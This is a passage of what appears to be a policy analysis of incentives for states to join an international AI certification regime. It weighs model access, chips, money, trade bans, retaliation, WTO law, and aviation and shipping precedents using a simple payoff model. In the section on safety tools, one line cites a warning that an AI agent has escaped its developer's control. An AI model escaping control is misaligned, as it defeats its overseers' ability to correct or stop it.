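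A generous benefit can weaken the regime if the recipient keeps it after leaving. O'Keefe gives the example of a state that defects and keeps the shared computing hardware and its copies of model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. Sharing therefore has to strengthen the recipient but leave it with something to lose by defecting. Cloud accounts and annual payments do this better than hardware, but they make the recipient more dependent.

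That dependence can make the benefit worth less to recipients. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) warns that frontier states could break their promises, or wait until a country relies on their AI and then threaten to withdraw it. A government that saw a 40% chance of losing a benefit worth 10 would value it at 6. In the ten-state example, 6 is not enough, although 10 would be ample. A benefit that is easy to withdraw from a member that cheats is also easy to withdraw from an honest one, so recipients might want an independent body to decide when a supplier may cut them off.

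### Access to frontier models

Access to an AI model can be reserved for member states only if its developer hosts it and lets customers use it over the internet, rather than publishing its weights. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest that a public-private partnership, the Frontier AI Collaborative, could buy or develop advanced systems and offer access to states that accept a governance regime. They doubt that it could spread the most useful systems widely without also spreading dangerous ones.

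Most governments would not have to join a certification regime to get ordinary access to AI. Dennis and colleagues found that in January 2025 OpenAI kept ChatGPT out of only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine. They call this the problem of redundancy, meaning that markets may deliver a benefit without any scheme to share it. Price was the larger obstacle. Moderate monthly use of one leading model through its programming interface cost about $18, which was 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A discount would have been valuable there, but its value falls as AI of a given capability gets cheaper, which has been happening fast.

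A regime would have more to offer if the best models became harder to get. Governments already have the power to restrict access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If such restrictions became normal, certified states might get access that others lacked. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction as a favour. The recipient would have to join to regain something it used to have, and might reasonably regard the offer as a penalty for staying out.

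Some proposals would give members a stake in making the models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes several in which only a joint international laboratory could train models above a certain size. One of these, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), would distribute the benefits among member states and give influence over AI development to countries that would be left out of a race. This would attract countries that could never afford a frontier laboratory, but the United States would have to give up an advantage it already has. The benefit therefore raises A for most states but raises L for the United States, the state that matters most.

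### Money

Cash is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on whatever it needs. Dennis and colleagues describe several possible sources. Companies could promise to donate part of any extraordinary future profits, a proposal known as the Windfall Clause. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or pay into an international fund.

Such promises have a discouraging record. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, with any profits above the cap to go to its non-profit parent, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to remove the cap to attract investment. A government asked to pay for regulation now in return for a share of profits later would want a firmer guarantee.

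Sharing the gains could also make racing less attractive. Dennis and colleagues reason that a state has less to fear from losing if it expects a share of what the winner gains. But in Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival powers, a payment that a defector could collect even after losing the race would make cheating more tempting. If only states that kept the agreement were paid, and this raised the value of cooperation from 1 to 1.2, a state would need an 89% chance of winning before it broke the agreement, up from 74%.

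Sharing technology is riskier than sharing money because it can bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to tempt it into a race it would otherwise have avoided, as some models discussed by Dennis and colleagues suggest.

### Monitoring and a say in the rules

Unlike the other benefits, monitoring mostly reduces C, the cost of compliance. Trager and colleagues would let small or poor countries ask the IAIO to monitor their firms. In the ten-state example, if inspectors and equipment made up half of the 10 that a state pays for restraint, and the regime covered that half, the state would be only 2 short of breaking even. Monitoring makes up little of a frontier state's cost, since it can afford a regulator and worries more about lost business.

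A frontier state would greatly value being able to monitor its rival. Better evidence of the rival's compliance would reduce the chance that it could secretly get ahead, and fear of that is the main reason to defect first. The certifier could reserve detailed audit findings for members, although the certificates themselves would have to be public for trade rules to refer to them. Neither the United States nor China can get this benefit unless the other also joins, so it gives neither a reason to join first.

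Members lose nothing by denying outsiders a vote. Many governments would like one, since most AI rules have been written without them. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of membership in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. But each vote loses value as more states join, because one vote in ten is less likely to decide an issue than one in four. Frontier states would also want more than an equal share of the votes, because the rules would bind their companies most.

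Graded membership might reconcile these demands. Belfield points to the F-35 fighter programme, which sorted its foreign partners into three tiers by contribution. A partner's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts it could bid for and how soon it got its aircraft. An AI regime could reserve more influence or earlier access for states that accepted stricter duties. But the division between tiers might resemble the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which many governments resent.

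### What outsiders can get without joining

In the ten-state example, a rival source supplied 5 of the 7 that the regime had to offer. Access to models may now be close to that case. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A ministry that wants to translate documents or write software will seldom notice a three-month lag. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026), and every month may matter to a defender. Early access to defensive tools might therefore attract states to the regime, but general access to chatbots would add little.

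No regime can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can run smaller models on ordinary computers, where cloud companies cannot monitor them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards informal channels and foreign suppliers, where regulators see less. If this is right, an unattractive membership offer would leave the regime with fewer members and less knowledge of what outsiders were doing.

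Free models do not remove the need for chips, however. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study that found only 30 countries had public cloud facilities with the processors that AI needs. Using a model has become cheap, but training a new frontier model is still expensive. The suppliers of free models also depend on chips. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which develops Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A regime that controlled chips could therefore weaken a rival source of models, though only slowly.

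Huawei offers a partial substitute for those chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). Chinese companies are themselves short of computing power, so Huawei probably has few chips to spare for other countries. Belfield judged in 2024 that an independent Chinese supply was years if not decades away. That still looks reasonable for training frontier models, but less so for running models, which is what most countries want chips for. O'Keefe concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken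 his scheme unless China were a member. Access to American chips is therefore likely to become a weaker incentive to join, and in a decade it might be little incentive at all.

Smugglers are another source of chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that American prosecutors broke up one network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. Smuggling on that scale is enough to help a determined company, but a government planning a national data centre would want a supplier that offers repairs and a warranty.

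American policy is a bigger obstacle than either. The US government controls much of the supply of advanced chips and allocates them for reasons that have little to do with how well the buyer regulates AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. Under a rule like this, a country could meet every safety standard and still be refused chips because of its customers. A country with no AI law could meanwhile receive chips because it is friendly with the United States, so the regime's offer of chips would be worth nothing to it.

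To make chips a member-only benefit, the United States would have to refuse them to friendly governments that failed certification and license them to certified governments it might prefer to pressure. It would give up a tool it now uses for trade, diplomacy and competition with China. American companies would lose some sales, though they might gain others if certification opened markets that security rules now close. Dennis and colleagues think the wish for a larger share of emerging markets could lead frontier states to support sharing. But selling American technology to every country except China would serve that wish at least as well as selling it only to certified states.

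### The dilemma over safety tools

Some benefits are dangerous to withhold from non-members, such as a test that detects whether a model can help make a pathogen, or a warning that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control. Withholding these gives non-members a reason to join, but it also makes an accident in their territory more likely, and the harm could reach everyone. Sharing them reduces that risk but removes that reason to join.

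Suppose the four members in the ten-state example have a safety tool that costs nothing to copy. The tool is worth 7 to any state that uses it, and each state's use also gives every other state a safety benefit worth 1.

| What the four members do | What the other six do | Each original member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Share the tool with everyone | Stay out | 18 |
| Reserve it for members | Join | 36 |
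| Reserve it for members | Stay out | 12 |

Reserving the tool for members gains 18 if the others join and loses 6 if they do not, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance that they join is above 25%. If each state's use of the tool made every other state safer by 3 instead of 1, the chance would have to be above 50%. The case for using a tool as an inducement is therefore weaker when the tool does more to protect people abroad.

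The members would also struggle to keep withholding the tool. Once the others had refused to join, each member could raise its payoff from 12 to 18 by sharing it, so outsiders who foresaw this would wait rather than join. The threat to withhold the tool is hardest to believe just after an accident, when outsiders most need it and members are most frightened.

Withholding a tool has a further drawback if outsiders could improve it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should give their foreign counterparts. It notes that both institutes have limited capacity. If they shared evaluation methods, test results and early research, other countries could contribute to the work instead of repeating it. According to the paper, sharing would also build trust and reduce the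 risk of a race to the bottom, both of which a certification regime would need before it could exist.

The regime could avoid the dilemma by sharing benefits that mainly protect others and reserving for members those that mainly enrich the user. Every state would get warnings and basic tests, while only members would get chips, cheap computing and early commercial access. There is a precedent in space, where the United States shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions, as Dennis and colleagues note. However, the regime would have fewer benefits left to attract members. If safety tools made up 3 of the 7 units of benefit that a state needed to join, the other benefits would have to grow by 3.

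The regime could also share the information with every state but limit help in using it to members. Any government could download a test for dangerous capabilities, but many would lack the staff and computing power to run it and interpret the result. Members could get visiting specialists, reserved computing time and a staffed telephone line for incidents. This would reduce the dilemma but not remove it, because outsiders would still be less well protected than members.

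Dennis and colleagues describe an approach to powerful defensive systems called structured access, in which the developer hosts the system, limits how users can change it and watches for misuse. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international body could use advanced AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, although such a system could also help an attacker. Under structured access, members could run the system on their own networks while outsiders received only the repairs. A repair to widely used software would protect hospitals in every country that installed it, and access to the system would remain a benefit of membership. This arrangement would last until someone published a comparable system with downloadable weights, which might take six or seven months on current trends in cybersecurity.

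## Penalties for staying outside

Providing benefits takes a lot of resources because every state that joins must receive them. Penalties burden the members only while there are outsiders to punish, so a penalty that persuaded every state to join would place no burden on them. P stands for these penalties in the participation condition, and the IAIO proposal relies on them more than on benefits.

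### The two bans

Trager and colleagues propose "conditional market access", under which each certified state would allow the import or sale of AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain was certified. This would keep out a chatbot from an uncertified state, as well as a medical scanner built in a certified state if its image-reading software came from an uncertified one. Manufacturers everywhere would therefore have a reason to drop suppliers in uncertified states.

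Under the other ban, members would refuse to export AI chips, models and other inputs to uncertified states. Governments already coordinate such refusals for missile parts and chemicals with military uses. Under their "no undercut" policy, a buyer refused by one supplier cannot simply go to another. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since supplier governments also restrict chips for other reasons.

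The export ban denies non-members the same chips that the regime offers to members. A designer can count the value of those chips as a benefit of joining or as a penalty for staying out, but counting it as both would make the regime look stronger than it is.

A ban on chip sales to non-members and a ban on importing their AI would affect different states. A Gulf state building data centres sells little AI abroad, so it would mainly be hurt by the loss of chips. The import ban would do more harm to France, whose company Mistral sells models to neighbouring countries. China would lose export sales, but the chip ban would partly duplicate existing American controls. The United States would mainly lose foreign customers, unless Taiwan also withheld chip manufacturing and the Netherlands withheld chipmaking equipment.

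### The tipping point

In the ten-state example, four states restrain their developers, and a fifth would be 7 worse off if it joined. Suppose each member's bans make every outsider 1.5 worse off. With four members, the penalty for staying outside is 6, which is less than the 7 an outsider would lose by joining, so the group does not grow. With five members, the penalty is 7.5, so an outsider does better by joining, and each state that joins raises the penalty for those still outside by another 1.5.

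A group of five would be unstable, because a member that left would save 7 and lose only 6 from the other four members' bans. A group of six would be stable, because a member that left would still save 7 but would lose 7.5. A regime that starts with four members therefore stays at four, while one that starts with six grows to ten. Founders could get past the tipping point with a minimum participation clause that binds no one until six states have joined.

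Bans do harm when they don't lead any more states to join. With four members, a ban lowers each of the six outsiders' payoffs by 6 and the ten states' combined payoff from 80 to 44.

### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Bans also hurt the states that impose them, which lose products and customers. Suppose each member loses 0.5 for every state it excludes. With six members and four states outside, each member loses 2. A member could avoid that loss by dropping its own bans and relying on the other five to maintain theirs. If every member reasons this way, nobody enforces the bans, and the free-riding they were meant to prevent on safety recurs in enforcement.

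Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement part of the standard. After some lead time, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to get or keep its certificate. In the example, a member that dropped its bans would still save 2, but it would lose its certificate and face bans from the other five members, which would cost it 7.5.

Trager and colleagues say that writing the punishment into every member's law reverses the usual collective-action problem, though only "to some extent". Normally a government has to find the political will to punish a violator, and it would rather another government did so. When the punishment is already law, a government that wants to avoid punishing anyone has to persuade the other members to change the standard, so the opponents of enforcement have to do the organising.

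In the example, the rule deters a member from dropping its bans while keeping up its other duties, but not from leaving altogether. Leaving saves the member 9 (7 on restraint and 2 on enforcement), which is more than the 7.5 it would lose. The cost of enforcement therefore moves the tipping point.

| States already in | What their bans cost an outsider | Net cost of joining if bans are free to impose | Net cost of joining if each excluded state costs a member 0.5 |
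|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 13.5 | 7 | 7 |

Joining now pays only once six others are in, and a group needs seven members to sustain itself.

The rule also assumes that the certifier would withdraw a certificate. In a group of seven, expelling one member would leave six, which is too few to last at these costs, so the others would be tempted to overlook a member that had stopped enforcing. In a group of ten, expelling one would leave nine, none of which would want to leave. The threat of expulsion is therefore most credible in a large regime, and a new one might have to tolerate some lapses.

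Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that founders would need more political will to accept a binding duty to enforce than a request to do so, and that the departure of a large market could set off a cascade of exits.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known study of such penalties, Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), concerns climate change. It divides the world into 15 regions and lets each decide whether to join a club. Members must charge at least a set price for carbon dioxide emissions at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tests all 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10%. For each, he looks for a stable club, one in which no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

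| Carbon price per ton | Regions that join with no tariff | Regions that join with a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | None | All 15 from about 2% |
| $25 | None | 9 at 1%; all 15 from about 2% |
| $50 | None | About 3 at 2%, with no settled membership; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | None | About 4 at 9%, with no settled membership; fewer than 15 even at 10% |

Without sanctions, the only stable outcome was for each region to make the minimal effort it would have made anyway. Nordhaus also started the model with a group of countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and gave them no tariff to impose on outsiders. The group collapsed in every simulation.

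The climate club failed at high carbon prices because the cost of complying rises steeply with the price, while the cost of facing a given tariff stays the same. An AI regime would probably face the same limit. Modest trade penalties might persuade states to register data centres and test models, but would be much less likely to make a frontier state halt its largest training runs.

In one of Nordhaus's worked examples, the carbon price is $25, the tariff is 4%, and the other high-income countries have joined. The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside without the tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside with it. Only $15.6 billion of that $52.3 billion change in the incentive to join comes from escaping other countries' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs the United States would charge the remaining outsiders. A large importer can gain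 from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, and the importing government keeps the revenue.

An import ban raises no revenue and does not make the banned product cheaper. An AI regime that relied on bans would therefore lack most of what attracted the United States in that example. Nordhaus's results support the general idea of penalties for non-members, but they probably overstate how attractive bans would be to the states imposing them.

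The damage in his model also builds up gradually with each ton of carbon. He notes that a catastrophic threshold would raise different problems, which he did not model. AI's weakest-link risks may involve such a threshold.

### Later climate models

In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) use a more detailed model of trade, with 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, and let non-members retaliate. For each group of founders, they look for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

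| Founders | Highest price that brings in every country | Fall in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 per ton | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 per ton | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 per ton | 28.0% |

An ideal worldwide carbon tax would cut emissions by 41%, and the strongest club achieves about two-thirds of that. The founders' share of world trade determines how strict the standard can be.

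The model also shows a tipping process among unequal countries. When the European Union and the United States start the club, Brazil, Canada, South Korea, Turkey and a group of smaller Eurasian countries join in the first round because they trade heavily with the founders. Their membership makes staying out costlier for others. Japan joins in the fourth round, China in the fifth, and Australia and India in the sixth. A state that would refuse to join a small club may therefore join once the club has grown, even if its own views have not changed.

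Bourany (2025) reports a less encouraging result in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, which looks for the climate club that would most improve world welfare. The best club sets a carbon price of $110 per ton among its members and a 50% tariff on outsiders' goods, five times the highest rate that Nordhaus tested. Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran still stay out, because tariffs can take away only what a country gains from trade. To find that limit, Bourany simulates every other country putting a 500% tariff on a single target. Europe, China, Japan and South Korea lose the equivalent of more than 5% of their consumption. The United States, Russia and the Middle East lose less because trade matters less to their economies.

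The states that stay out of Bourany's club are those whose main industry would shrink under the carbon tax. In AI, the corresponding states are the United States and China, whose companies would bear the heaviest licensing duties. China's dependence on trade makes it easier to pressure than the United States. But if either government believed that restraint would deprive it of military superiority, L could exceed any loss of trade.

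A more targeted penalty might be more effective. In Bourany's model, adding a tariff of about 30% on oil and gas from non-members reduces the producers' main source of income enough that they join. A penalty involving chips might have a similar effect in AI.

### Can importers trace the AI in a product?

An import ban works only if customs officers and buyers can tell which products contain or were made with uncertified AI, and often they could not. If an engineer uses an uncertified model to design a pump, nobody can tell by inspecting the pump. A company could also download an uncertified model, retrain it and rename it.

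Forestry has a similar problem, because certified and uncertified wood look alike. The Forest Stewardship Council deals with it through chain-of-custody certification, which requires every business that handles the wood, from the forest to the shop, to be certified. Trager and colleagues think AI products could have a similar paper trail, helped by techniques that mark a digital file's origin and reveal tampering. They accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

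A paper trail would probably work for AI that customers knowingly buy. A hospital knows who supplied its diagnostic software, and a bank has a contract with the company that hosts its model. Both could require proof of certification, and a supplier that made a false declaration could be prosecuted. A paper trail would not work for AI that someone used during design or office work without disclosing it. A regime could limit the ban to products that contain or provide a working AI system, and exempt those that AI only helped to make.

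The narrower ban would be easier to enforce, but it would put less pressure on outsiders. A country that exports clothes and copper would lose little from a ban on its AI products. Climate models suggest how much weaker the pressure could be. Bourany replaces the 50% tariff on all goods with a charge on the carbon emitted in making them. To keep the same countries in, the club has to charge $1,250 per ton, about eleven times its domestic tax, because making most goods emits so little carbon relative to their price. If trade law barred the club from charging outsiders more than its own firms, its best option would be to charge both $45 per ton, and it would have far fewer members.

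Nordhaus avoids the problem with a uniform tariff. Customs officers already know which country a shipment comes from, so they would not need to measure its carbon content. An AI regime could likewise put a small tariff on all goods from uncertified states. This would remove the need for tracing and raise revenue for the members. However, it would also punish farmers and textile workers for their government's failure to license data centres, and it would be harder to defend in law.

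### Would large markets accept the cost?

Members would gain from punishing outsiders with small tariffs like Nordhaus's, but bans would hurt them because they would have to give up products that their own people want.

The loss would fall unevenly. Using a model with three closely connected trading regions, Devarajan, Go and colleagues find in *Trade Policy as Climate Policy* that members of a climate club suffer when they punish an outsider if their factories and the outsider's depend on each other. The club's own tariffs would badly hurt Mexico and Canada if the United States stayed out, and East and South-East Asia if China did. Devarajan and colleagues conclude that climate clubs are fragile, and that bringing every region in takes higher tariffs than Nordhaus recommended.

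This problem could be worse for AI because a few companies supply the best models. Suppose nine of the ten states are members, and the tenth makes models they cannot easily replace, so each member loses 6 instead of 0.5 by excluding it. A member that left would gain 13 and lose 12 from the bans it would then face, so even a club of nine would break up. Members could bear the loss from banning a minor AI producer's products, but the regime most needs to influence the major producers.

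This cost arises only if the outsider stays out, and a state facing nine closed markets might well join first. Even if it didn't, a long lead time would let companies find other suppliers. Downloadable models could do much of the routine work, but the best are Chinese, so this would help only if China was certified or members allowed models already in use. Members could also tax uncertified AI services instead of banning them, which would raise revenue and let the most valuable uses continue.

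Some businesses would welcome a ban. European AI developers would gain customers if American models were excluded from the European market, so they might lobby to keep the ban in force. Their support would make enforcement more likely, but it would also encourage outsiders to call the safety standard protectionist.

These replies are convincing for an outsider of moderate size but much weaker for the United States. European companies rely on American cloud services and models. A European government that blocked both would see the damage at once, while the gain in safety would be uncertain and shared with the whole world.

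### Retaliation

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders would not retaliate against penalties, because his treaty would forbid it. Powerful states have retaliated in recent trade disputes. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, magnets and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them, and some car factories abroad soon had to stop production. In October it announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year under a truce in which the United States reduced some tariffs and suspended a rule extending its own export controls to more Chinese companies.

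The United States has used similar pressure against regulation it dislikes. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That October, the United States threatened tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees against governments that supported a worldwide carbon charge on shipping, and the International Maritime Organization postponed its vote for a year. A group of states preparing to ban uncertified American AI could expect at least as strong a response.

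In the ten-state example, retaliation raises the tipping point. Suppose each excluded state retaliates and makes every member lose another 1, on top of the 0.5 that members already lose. A state then benefits from joining only once seven others are in, and a group needs eight members to sustain itself. Devarajan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hagen and Schneider, which similarly concluded that stable coalitions must be larger when non-members can retaliate.

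A large enough club could still succeed. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, every country joined even though outsiders could retaliate. Bourany finds that the effect depends on how strongly outsiders retaliate. When they answer with tariffs a tenth as high as the club's, the best carbon tax falls below $100. When they match the club's tariffs, the trade war hurts them so much that a club charging 100% tariffs can bring in every country at a carbon tax of about $130, in which case nobody pays the tariffs.

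These models probably understate the danger of retaliation in the case of AI. In them, outsiders retaliate with tariffs on all members' trade. A real government can choose goods that are hard to replace and concentrate on the member most likely to give way. Suppose nine states are members and the tenth directs all its retaliation at one of them, imposing a loss of 10. That member would save 17.5 by leaving but lose 12 from the bans it would then face. The other eight could keep it in by paying it about 0.7 each, much less than the 3 each would lose if that member stopped restraining its developers. Members would therefore need a plan for sharing such losses before they threatened anyone, and stocks of the materials that an opponent could cut off.

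The seriousness of the problem depends on which states stay outside. If the United States and China were both members, few other states could retaliate effectively. If either stayed out, the members would have to be unusually united to carry out the bans, and states' conduct in 2025 suggests that many would back down.

### Trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) generally forbids members to ban imports or to treat one member's goods worse than another's. Trager and colleagues argue that AI bans could still be legal under exceptions in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. A parallel agreement on services, which would govern most sales of hosted AI, has similar exceptions.

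GATT Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they are not used for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. To decide whether a ban was necessary, a WTO panel would consider how important its aim was, how much it contributed to that aim and how much trade it restricted. It would also ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass if they reduced the risks effectively.

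A ban on AI from uncertified countries seems hardest to justify when a milder measure is available, and an importing state could instead test each foreign model. The United States once banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body objected, among other things, that the ban excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods because they came from uncertified countries. Jurisdictional certification would likewise exclude models from a careful AI developer in an uncertified state.

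The United States then made its rules more flexible, and the Appellate Body accepted them in 2001. In *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, Mavroidis and Tarr draw from this dispute the principle that an importer must accept goods from countries that reach the same objective by other means. The IAIO's outcome-based audits could satisfy this principle. Members could also admit products from individual developers that passed a full inspection. That would strengthen the legal case but weaken the penalty, because an uncertified state's best companies could keep exporting while its government did nothing.

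Mavroidis and Tarr believe a WTO panel would uphold their climate club, which includes a tariff of up to 10% on most goods from non-members, though they concede it raises unsettled questions. Their argument applies only partly to AI because it relies in part on an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which a WTO ruling on palm oil extended to measures that limit greenhouse gases. AI safety has no comparable resource to conserve, so an AI regime would have to rely on the exceptions for protecting life and health or for national security.

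The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) offers further support because it directs governments to base technical rules on international standards where these exist. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could supply those standards. But the agreement treats a standards body as international only if it is open to all WTO members. A club of selected allies would not qualify, so the IAIO would have to let any state apply.

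Article XXI, the security exception, looks broader. It lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in circumstances that include war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long maintained that each state decides for itself when this applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's use of the exception in its conflict with Ukraine, but ruled that panels may check whether an emergency exists. In 2022 other panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no such emergency. A peacetime ban on a friendly country's unlicensed AI would probably fail that test, while a ban on sending chips to a hostile military power would have a better chance.

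Amending the WTO's rules would settle these doubts. Nordhaus recommends amendments that would permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, partly because he thinks that forcing the tariffs into existing exceptions would make them less legitimate. But amendments would probably come too late for AI, since the only two the WTO has adopted took about twenty years to become law, as Mavroidis and Tarr point out in reply to Nordhaus.

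An unfavourable ruling might not stop the bans. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A state that loses before a panel can therefore block the ruling by appealing, unless it has agreed to settle appeals by arbitration instead. This could let members of an AI regime keep their bans and outsiders keep their retaliation.

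## What aviation, shipping, finance and ozone agreements show

Governments have tied market access to international rules for decades, so there is already evidence on how penalties for outsiders work. A country that oversees its airlines badly can lose flights to the United States, and one with weak controls on money laundering can lose foreign capital. Shipping and ozone agreements also tie market access to their rules. The IAIO proposal borrows from the aviation, finance and shipping regimes. Nearly every state takes part in all four, but some of the rules are enforced much better than others.

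### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes minimum safety standards and audits how well each government oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic control. It does not audit the airlines themselves. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, auditors draw on a list of 790 questions, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it satisfies. By the start of 2025, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members. If auditors find that lax oversight has created an immediate danger, ICAO tells every member, and each decides whether to act.

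Much of the pressure comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes how the agency uses this power. When a foreign airline applies to fly to the United States, or to carry passengers under an American airline's flight code, the FAA usually sends a small team for a week to check whether the airline's home regulator meets ICAO standards. If the regulator fails on any of eight elements, the FAA puts the whole country in Category 2. That country's airlines may keep any existing American services but may not start new ones.

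This is in effect jurisdictional certification, because a careful airline suffers for its regulator's failings. But according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, an airline from a Category 2 country can still offer new services if it hires the aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline elsewhere.

Two-thirds of the regulators that the FAA first assessed had deficiencies, but by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (FAA, 2022) presents this as broad evidence that the programme works. The comparison overstates the improvement, because the FAA removes a country from the list after four years if its airlines have no American business and its regulator has little contact with the agency. A failing country that gives up on the American market therefore raises the pass rate without becoming any safer.

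How hard a country works to regain its rating probably depends on how much it needs the market. The FAA downgraded Mexico, whose airlines rely heavily on American routes, in May 2021. *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (FAA, 2023) reports that the agency restored the top rating in September 2023 after sending experts several times to help. Thailand spent almost ten years in Category 2. *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (The Star, 2025) reports that the country resolved ICAO's most serious concern in 2017 but did not regain the American rating until April 2025. Thailand still received more than 35 million foreign tourists in 2024, so it could evidently manage without new flights to the United States.

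Among the 159 states ICAO has examined under its current system, the average score rose slowly, from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. States do much better at passing aviation laws (78%) than at resolving the safety problems they find (57%), and the gap is widening. Scores for the five elements that involve setting up a regulator rose by an average of 9.6 points over the decade, compared with about 3.7 for the three that involve using it. In West and Central Africa, the average is 83% for legislation and 36% for resolving safety problems.

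States also do not reliably keep the standard they have reached. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, 50 had improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had got worse, by an average of 15. The FAA judged in 2022 that its information about a foreign regulator becomes unreliable after two years without regular contact. An AI certificate could go out of date even faster. The FAA decided in 2022 to remove inactive countries sooner, but it suspended that policy two years later after "inquiries and questions", according to its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024).

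Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the audits began in 1999. ICAO gives the audits some of the credit, along with better technology and other safety measures, but nobody has separated their effects.

Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, and almost every state has since joined. A government that joins has to pay for a competent regulator, but small states can share one with their neighbours. The Soviet Union, a rival superpower, stayed out until 1970, even though the regime dealt with civilian safety and asked for no military concessions.

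### Shipping

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for its safety. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, writes rules on matters such as hull strength, lifeboats and oil pollution. Some countries earn fees by registering ships for owners anywhere in the world. Critics call these registries flags of convenience, since an owner can pick one for its low taxes or lenient labour rules. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, although few of the owners live there.

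The parties to SOLAS, the IMO's main safety treaty, register about 99% of the world's tonnage, even though such registries might be expected to stay out of the IMO's treaties and advertise their laxity. One reason is that members must give ships from non-member countries "no more favourable treatment" than their own, so an outsider's ship has to meet the treaty's requirements whenever it enters a member's port. Shipowners therefore save very little by registering in a non-member country, because they bear most of the compliance cost C anyway.

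Port inspectors make this rule effective. In 1982, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its cargo off Brittany, fourteen European governments agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. An inspector can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and the group can ban ships that repeatedly fail inspection. Governments elsewhere have formed similar groups.

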